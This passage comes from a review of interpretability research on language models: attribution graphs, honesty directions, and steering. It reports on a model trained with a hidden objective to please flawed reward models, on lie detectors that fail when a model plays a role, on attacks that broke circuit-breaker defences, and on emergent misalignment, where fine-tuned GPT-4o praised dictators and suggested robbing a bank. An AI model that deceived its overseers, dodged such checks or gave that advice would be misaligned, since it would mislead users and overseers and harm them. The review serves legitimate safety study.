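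In the poetry study, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku end the line with "habit" and change the words before it. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the necessary features.

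According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen later set two conditions for this kind of planning: a feature must predict the word before the model produces it, and it must causally affect whether the model produces it. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions.

### Chocolate in the soup

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of Haiku trained to please faulty reward models, the hidden objective from Anthropic's auditing exercise. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". An observer who knew about the objective might conclude that the model was pursuing it.

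In the graph, features related to the faults of reward models contributed to the answer "chocolate", and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". But most of the contribution came from features for ordinary cooking, such as one for herbs, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. The behaviour was therefore partly the pursuit of an aim and partly a habit, which one could not tell from the answer alone. The features related to reward models were also active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the topic.

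This bears on the critics' premise that the behaviours that matter for safety belong to the whole model and to none of its parts. Here, examining the parts helped the researchers distinguish two causes of one troubling behaviour. However, they already knew the model's objective, so they could recognise the relevant features more easily than they could in a model whose objective was unknown.

### How much of the model the features rebuild

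Ameisen and colleagues measured the quality of the reconstruction in several ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token match | Most likely next token in the replacement model and in the original | 50% (18-layer model) |
| Normalised reconstruction error | The transcoder's outputs and the neurons' real outputs | about 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) |
| Completeness score | Share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors | 0.80 (18-layer model, example graph) |
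| Replacement score | Share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt | 0.61 (same graph) |
| Similarity of effects | Direction of the change one layer after an intervention, in the local copy and in the original | about 0.8, where 1 is perfect |

The top-token match is the closest to a plain substitution test, since it uses no error corrections. The researchers tested tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy ones. Guessing among tens of thousands of tokens would score almost zero, so the 50% match shows that the features carry a lot of the relevant information. It is still a poor result for a substitute, because the 18-layer model got all of these tokens right. The test is harder than the GPT-4 dictionary's, which replaced the activity at a single layer, but it is incomplete because the replacement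 model uses all of the original's attention heads.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones, relative to how much the real outputs vary. It was nearly twice as large for Haiku as for the small model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

The completeness and replacement scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. For example, tokens might activate one feature that determines the answer, with errors supplying 20% of the input at each of the two steps. The completeness score is then 0.8, since 80% of the input is explained at each step. The replacement score is only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the tokens. The scores in the table are for a graph of how the small model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".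 With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

Pruning loses more. For a prompt about another acronym, the default setting cut a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers did not score the final diagrams of supernodes, from which they deliberately left out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics.

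### Why the local copy matches exactly

The local replacement model gives exactly the same answer as Haiku, with exactly the same probabilities. This sounds like a perfect reconstruction, but it follows from the way the researchers build the copy. If $y$ is the neurons' real output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's, they add the error $y - \hat{y}$, and

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

no matter what $\hat{y}$ is. A transcoder that always gave zero would match just as exactly, and its graph would have no features at all. The exact match is therefore no evidence that anyone has rebuilt the model. It makes the graph a complete account of one run, in which the unexplained part is labelled as such.

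Evidence for the explanation has to come from how little the errors contribute and from what happens when researchers change the model. They calculate the errors on the unaltered prompt and then hold them fixed, along with the attention patterns, so the copy can differ from the original after a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is accurate near the point of contact and less accurate further away.

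The graphs predict the effects of an intervention fairly well in nearby layers. Across 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the local copy and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, but the squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the real effect. Over many layers, the directions diverged and the predicted sizes became badly wrong.

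Larger dictionaries reproduced the neurons' outputs more accurately, but they predicted the direction of effects slightly worse and the size much worse. An incomplete list of features therefore can't be the only problem. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling partly causes the errors in size.

Anderson's doubts apply best to these long chains. A researcher who knows the features can predict how changing them will affect their neighbours, but has much more trouble calculating the effects many steps later. The Dallas swap still worked because the researchers changed whole groups of features strongly and had to predict only the resulting word.

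### Prompts without a useful graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. They write that faithfully describing the mechanisms apparently takes "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

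Errors are one reason for the failures. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace where they came from. Someone checking a model's safety would most want an explanation for unusual prompts like this one.

A second problem is feature splitting, which affects transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for one feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Grouping the features into supernodes fixes this, but researchers have to do it by hand for each prompt.

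Graphs also leave out inactive features, but sometimes it matters that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would normally be active. The team found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

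Each graph records only one run, which was already a problem in the work on addition, but some parts do recur in other settings. The lookup table feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which Haiku uses for 36 + 59, is also active when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Knowing what a part does in addition therefore helped predict what the model would do in new conditions, and few people would have guessed from the model's behaviour that citations and sums share a component.

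Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### Explaining attention

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they leave out the most important step in many tasks. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed that the second "Sally" came from the first, but not why the model attended to the first one. Earlier work on induction heads could explain this.

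Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before a final normalisation, the score that determines how much a head attends to a position is a product of the activity at two places: the position that is gathering information and the one it might draw from. If the first is a sum of features $q_i$ and the second a sum of features $k_j$, then

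$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)^{\!\top} W \Big(\sum_j k_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i^{\top} W k_j.$$

Researchers can therefore list the pairs of features that contribute most to a head's score. They also record which heads carried each edge of the graph.

In the example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the calculation of these scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate, as in the self-repair found in smaller models.

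The method also clarified how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attend to whichever option has active "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. Lieberum and colleagues had studied only the last stage of this process in Chinchilla, where heads copy the letter of the right answer. Kamath and colleagues traced an earlier stage but could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes obscured part of the computation.

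When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads responds when the colour fits the fruit and another responds when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A top-down search for the expected two steps could have missed this mechanism.

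However, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders for these graphs, so effects that pass through layers of neurons are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The graphs also do not automatically show why an attention head ignored the other positions.

By 2026, outside researchers could use related tools. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers graphs from the OpenMOSS project that include attention.

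### Other models and other parts

Anthropic made the basic method available for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). By August, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers report that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, but that the mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's and errors often blocked the tracing.

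*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a useful check because it covers a task that others had already explained, in which GPT-2 has to produce a number greater than an earlier one. Goodfire concluded that the transcoder can find real structure with little guidance, but may divide the mechanism differently from the earlier account.

The joint publication also includes a warning about judging explanations by their outputs. Researchers further trained GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original model's more closely. A standard measure of the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how complete the explanation is, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

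Complete substitution has worked better in an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 targeted neuron layers in FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders, without error corrections. On 512 prompts, the altered model produced images that were qualitatively the same as the original model's, but not identical. This test is more forgiving than choosing the right word, because an image can look right even when many of its details have changed.

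It is also unclear whether features are the best parts to divide a model into. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than single neurons on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons in the layers they studied can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. If this holds for harder tasks, researchers could trace circuits in the original model and would not need to ask whether a copy works the same way.

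### Deep circuits that look shallow

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every output correctly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network they built by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the two results.

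The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features detected the four combinations of inputs that make the whole statement true, and supplied the outputs of both layers directly. The network itself uses two steps, since cutting the connection between its two layers makes it fail, but someone reading the resulting graph would conclude that it works in one.

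Training encourages this because the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Once a feature is active, contributing to another layer adds little to the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty grows with the combined length of a feature's output directions. If we ignore a final adjustment, a feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers adds $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ to the penalty, while two separate features, one for each layer, would add 2.

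Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

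Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated the risk that shortening the graphs to make them readable could remove real steps. In the prompt about Copenhagen, they saw signs that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers, a process that disappears when the transcoder merges the repeated features.

This weakens some conclusions about Haiku more than others. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer, which showed that the intermediate step exists. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" are less certain, because they might be a memorised shortcut or partly a product of the transcoder's bias towards short paths. More generally, a graph that shows no intermediate reasoning is poor evidence that the model recalled its answer rather than calculating it.

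### Whose concepts the labels describe

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the explanation depends on categories, labels and groupings supplied by the people who read the graphs, which it calls "ontological scaffolding". Researchers risk imposing a concept on the model and then treating it as something they discovered there.

Feature labels can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from ordinary texts, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check features related to refusal or deception as completely.

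The interventions answer part of the criticism. A researcher can choose to call a group of features "California", but has no control over whether Haiku says "Sacramento" when they are active. A label that merely reflected the researcher's expectations would usually fail such a test. The tests are coarse, though, because researchers generally change several features at once and use the layer where the effect is greatest. Somewhat different groups and labels might also pass.

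Automation removes some of the labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels the features and forms the supernodes, at a cost of about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. This makes the method cheaper and more consistent, but it still relies on human concepts, because language models learn their categories from human writing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also processes images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

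Pafla and colleagues focus mainly on people who use AI at work. In their example of a clinic, a simple scoring rule lets a nurse see exactly how one test result would change a patient's priority, whereas a chatbot gives plausible reasons but no dependable link between a fact and its effect. An attribution graph that takes an expert an hour or two to read wouldn't help this nurse. Pafla and colleagues accept that such tools can be valuable for analysis and debugging, so their objection is more about who can use the graphs than about whether the features are real.

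Researchers can also use a graph without naming its features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a method that uses the structure of each step's graph to look for faulty steps in a model's written reasoning. The structure may be enough to flag a likely mistake, but researchers still have to interpret the features to find out what went wrong.

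## Representation engineering and the control of honesty

Attribution graphs lead from features to an answer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues started instead from a concept, such as honesty, and looked for a direction in the model's activations that correlates with it. The substitution test does not apply to their work because they did not try to rebuild the model's behaviour from its parts. Their work can still be judged by whether such directions let anyone predict what a model will do, and whether they control it better than a plain request.

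### Extracting, reading and adding a direction

Zou and colleagues call their basic method *linear artificial tomography*, by analogy with brain scans. For honesty it has six steps:

1. Take a set of true statements and write two prompts for each. One tells a chat model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest, but the statement is the same.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activity at each token of the statement.
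3. Subtract the dishonest activity from the honest activity, and reverse the sign of every second difference.
4. Use *principal component analysis*, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which these differences vary most.
5. To read the model, multiply its activity by this direction number by number and add up the results. A high score suggests honesty.
6. To control the model, add a multiple of the direction to its activity while it writes, or subtract one to make it less honest.

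Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find a direction for honesty. Researchers also need a few labelled examples to choose the best layer and to identify which end of the direction means honesty, since principal component analysis doesn't determine this.

Suppose a model's activity at one layer consisted of only two numbers, and four statements gave these results:

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
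|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 12) | (4, 2) | (5, 10) |
| 2 | (8, 13) | (3, 3) | (5, 10) |
| 3 | (12, 7) | (1, 5) | (11, 2) |
| 4 | (13, 6) | (2, 4) | (11, 2) |

Reversing the sign of every second difference gives (5, 10), (−5, −10), (11, 2) and (−11, −2). These vary most along the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The reversal matters because principal component analysis first subtracts the average. Without the reversal, the average would be (8, 6), the shift from dishonest to honest that the researcher wants to find. Subtracting it would leave only (−3, 4) and (3, −4), and the method would return a direction perpendicular to the correct one.

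The first statement scores $0.8 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 12 = 14.4$ with the honest prompt and 4.4 with the dishonest one. The other statements also score about 14 and 4. If the model answers a new question with activity (3, 4), the score is 4.8, which looks dishonest. Adding ten times $v$ gives

$$(3, 4) + 10 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (11, 10),$$

which scores 14.8. In a real model each layer has thousands of numbers, and researchers often change several layers at once.

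### Lie detection and TruthfulQA

On new examples, the honesty direction predicted with more than 90% accuracy which of the two instructions the model had received. Zou and colleagues also built a lie detector that adds up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student with a D− who had secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook and now had to report a grade. The detector responded more strongly when the model had an extra reason to lie and claimed a B+. It also responded when the model was only considering what might happen if it lied, so it seems to detect the topic of lying as well as lies.

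Zou and colleagues' best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Normally, the model sees no solved examples first (a *zero-shot* test), and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored 35.9% this way. They raised its score to 54.0%, the best result at the time.

The researchers achieved this result with a *contrast vector*. For every question, they also ran the model with the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and added the difference in activity to the normal run. The vector changes with the question, and the method takes more than three times the usual computing power. Adding one fixed direction instead raised the score only to 42.4%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the effect of contrast vectors raised it to 47.5%, and the tuned model needs almost no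 extra computing power in use. Simply telling the model to be more truthful did not help on this test.

Zou and colleagues also used a truthfulness direction to choose among the answer options without changing the model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this method chose correctly 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the normal method. They concluded that the model often knows the truth and says something else, which they call dishonesty. But the model scored 59.2% when they asked it to describe in words how truthful each option was. Changing the way of asking therefore closes nearly three quarters of the gap, and the normal method may simply favour sentences that people write often.

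### Circuit breakers

In Vicuna-13B, a direction for harmfulness separated harmful from harmless requests more than 90% of the time, even when jailbreaks got the model to comply. Under an automated jailbreak, amplifying this direction raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method fine-tunes a model so that its activity no longer resembles the original model's when it produces harmful text, but stays the same on harmless text. The model then tends to break off or produce nonsense instead of harmful instructions. Despite its name, the method does not involve circuits in the sense of components and connections. Across a range of attacks on Llama 3, the average success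 rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on general ability fell by less than 1%.

The reasoning behind the defence implies that if every attack has to pass through the same internal states to get a harmful answer, blocking those states should stop even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Later tests did not support this. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke the defence every time with a modified attack, though the attack assumes more access than most attackers have. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested several defences against attackers who adapt to them, also reports a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on a standard set of harmful requests.

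A method that strengthens a safety circuit inside the model did better than circuit breakers in one comparison. According to *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), Llama 3 responded safely to 84% of 100 jailbreak prompts without extra defence, to 65% with circuit breakers and to 99% with the circuit-guided method. This is weak evidence for working from circuits, because the prompts were fixed in advance and not adapted to the defences. The paper also describes circuit breakers as steering the model towards refusal, which the main 2024 version of circuit breakers does not do.

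### AxBench

Zou and colleagues compared their methods mostly with other ways of changing a model's activity. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. It used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in computer code, came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that express it, and the researchers paired these with ordinary responses to make 144 training examples.

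In the detection task, a method has to say whether a passage contains the concept. Scoring works as it did for the detectors of harmful requests, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the model follows ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

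$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which punishes a failure on any one of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
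| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Simple directions detect concepts very well, but most of these concepts seem easy to detect, since a program that only counts words (last row) does nearly as well as the best directions. Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score of ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did not improve.

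The linear probe is nearly the best method for detection but nearly the worst for steering. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern with directions for how pleasant a situation is, where the direction that classified best hardly changed the model's behaviour. A direction can therefore carry information about a concept even if the model doesn't use that direction. Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the sparse autoencoders' labels by choosing each feature with the help of the training examples. Detection rose to 0.917, but steering fell slightly to 0.157.

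### How fair the comparison was

Wu and colleagues tested linear artificial tomography on randomly paired examples, although Zou and colleagues had recommended pairs that differ only in the concept. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs in *RealControlBench* and found that the method made models follow formatting rules about as well as the difference between averages did. Random pairing therefore probably explains part of the method's low score in 2025.

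Many of the sparse autoencoders' automatic labels were also shallow or wrong, which put them at a disadvantage. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features by matching them with the tags that people give to posts on question-and-answer forums, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate strength for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to one of the fine-tuning methods but still did worse than prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the question is how well a direction captures a concept, but someone who only wants to control the model can make use of that training.

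Newer steering methods had not overtaken prompting by the autumn of 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods and measured their effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety as well as on the target concept. Some newer steering methods made models express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these caused more side effects. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because researchers can increase its strength gradually and get stronger effects than a prompt gives.

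Cai and colleagues gave models harder tasks. In one, they extracted directions from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then added the direction to prompts that lacked the instruction. Prompting with the instruction succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, while the best internal method succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. No internal method got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!", probably because adding the same direction at every token is a poor way to specify an exact sentence.

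In the same study, linear artificial tomography was the best method for helping two of three models judge whether an agent's next action was safe. It beat prompting by only one or two percentage points, with accuracies of 48% and 51%. Random guessing would do about as well on a question with two possible answers, although the researchers also counted unreadable answers as wrong.

Advocates of steering can reply that prompts can't do some jobs. A user can talk a model out of its instructions, and instructions won't stop a model that is disposed to deceive its developers. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they learned something they could not rely on the model to report. The comparisons weaken the case for steering as an everyday means of control, but they bear much less on its value for investigating a model that may not cooperate.

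### What a truth direction tracks

To use a direction in an investigation, researchers need to know what it measures. The method returns a direction for whatever concept they choose, whether or not the model uses it. Zou and colleagues point out that their examples need no labels, which avoids some human bias, but the prompt still names the concept.

The direction may also track something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Suppose the first number in the two-number example represented honesty and the second confidence. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes the two because the model was more confident whenever it was honest. A confident lie with activity (2, 18) would then score 12.4, much closer to the honest statements than to the dishonest ones. More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but confident lies or unconfident honest statements would.

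*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes tests of this kind, using texts in which the true statement is the less likely one, contradicts what the model's current character believes, or goes against the model's instructions. Confusing truth with these other properties could explain why lie detectors fail when a model plays a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) likewise warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of what the model believes.

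In the experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model receives a secret in its prompt and may lie about it. A direction recovered the secret without error, but possibly only from a stored copy of the prompt. If so, using that direction as a detector would not show whether a model is lying about something it worked out for itself. The best method of fitting the detector also required labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught lying.

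*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes can find it from simple examples. If that trend holds, the method should improve as models do. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the direction depends on the layer, the type of task and the instructions. Probe accuracy can drop to chance when judging a statement requires counting over a list of more than two items, even if the model has learned the facts involved.

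Zou and colleagues mainly answer this problem by asking for several kinds of evidence. Researchers should check that a direction predicts the concept on unfamiliar examples, that adding it changes behaviour, that removing it damages performance, and that putting it back restores performance. These are good tests, and the probe that classifies well but can't steer the model shows why the first test is not enough. But a direction that mixes honesty with confidence could still pass all of them, since adding it would also make the model more honest.

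### Inputs that move the wrong way

The same direction can have opposite effects on different inputs, so an average improvement can hide many cases that got worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that, for many of the less steerable behaviours, steering moved the model away from the target behaviour on almost half of the inputs. This was partly because models were easier to steer towards some answer options than others, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they extracted the direction.

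Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a way to anticipate this. Steering works better when the differences between paired activities point in similar directions. A common measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (5, 10) and (11, 2) it is

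$$\frac{5 \times 11 + 10 \times 2}{\sqrt{125} \times \sqrt{125}} = 0.6.$$

If the activation differences between the pairs for a behaviour mostly point in different directions, the model probably has no single direction for that behaviour, and a researcher can check this before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the direction also stabilises with fewer examples for behaviours that are easier to steer.

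Steering can damage abilities unrelated to its target. When Cai and colleagues used linear artificial tomography to shorten Llama 3.1's mathematical reasoning, the reasoning became 20% shorter, but accuracy fell from 51% to 31%. A prompt shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47%. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adding a direction for happiness to a Llama 2 model that had refused every harmful request in their test made it comply with all of them.

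Superposition offers one explanation. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, note that pushing along one direction can disturb others that overlap with it. The disturbance could also come from later layers, which process the altered activity in ways the researcher has not studied. Finding out which happened would require looking at the components, because the direction contains no information about how the model computed it or what uses it.

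### The comparison with thermodynamics

Advocates can say that nobody needs the components, just as engineers don't need to follow molecules to predict how a gas behaves. If a sealed tank holds gas at 2 bar and 300 kelvin, heating it to 360 kelvin raises the pressure to about 2.4 bar, because pressure rises in proportion to temperature. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the pressure in advance, even for tanks and gases that nobody has tested. A science at its own level has both measurable quantities and laws that connect them.

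Zou and colleagues came closest to such a law with risk. In decision theory, the risk of an action is its expected loss:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} \text{probability} \times \text{loss},$$

where good outcomes count as zero loss. An action with an 80% chance of gaining 5 and a 20% chance of losing 10 has a risk of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. The researchers extracted separate directions for probability, for how good an outcome is, and for risk. They had a larger model list five likely consequences of each action, calculated the risk from the first two readings, and compared it with the direct reading. After they took logarithms of the calculated risks, the two rose together along a roughly straight line, especially in earlier layers.

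This is the right kind of result because it relates high-level quantities without referring to individual neurons, but it is still far from a gas law. It is a correlation in one model, and part of it could come from a general direction for "something bad may happen", which would influence all three readings.

Control has no comparable rule, so nobody can calculate beforehand how much of a direction to add for a given effect. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best, like an engineer who has to heat every new tank to learn how its pressure responds. Braun and colleagues' finding predicts which behaviours will be easier to steer, but not what will happen on a particular input. A much more ambitious prediction, that circuit breakers would stop unforeseen attacks, turned out to be wrong.

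Representation engineering therefore doesn't yet pass the test that critics say circuit analysis fails. It deals with concepts that matter for safety in models of many sizes, often with little effort. But its predictions mostly concern the direction of an average effect, and they become unreliable on unusual inputs, where a safety team needs them most. Circuit researchers have made sharper predictions about much smaller matters, such as that "@@" would disrupt a line break or that a long nested list would get too few brackets.

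High-level laws of language models may still exist. Physicists measured temperature for well over a century before they had a satisfactory theory of heat, and representation engineering is only a few years old. But Anderson's argument doesn't guarantee that researchers will find such laws for whatever quantity they choose to measure. He expected new concepts to appear at each level of organisation, and "honesty" is an old concept, borrowed from people, that may or may not be a useful way to classify a model's activity.

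## Emergent misalignment explained from both directions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have tried to explain it both with features and with directions across whole layers.

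### Insecure code and advice to rob a bank

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it.

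Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. But Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned.

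Emergent misalignment is a fair test of the dispute over circuits. It concerns the whole model, since the harmful answers appear on many subjects, and researchers discovered it by asking the model questions rather than examining its internals. Critics of circuit analysis expect an account built from parts to fail to explain this kind of behaviour. Emergent misalignment also tests top-down methods, because the training data doesn't name a concept that links insecure code to bank robbery, so researchers have to find one.

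### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the activity of one middle layer, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
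2. They added each of these features to the original model's activity, and kept the ten that made its answers most misaligned while no more than 10% became incoherent.
3. They read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour. The change in this feature also separated all misaligned models in the study from all aligned ones.

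Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people as it learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on bad advice favours any change that makes bad advice more likely, including strengthening a character who gives bad advice and also recommends crimes.

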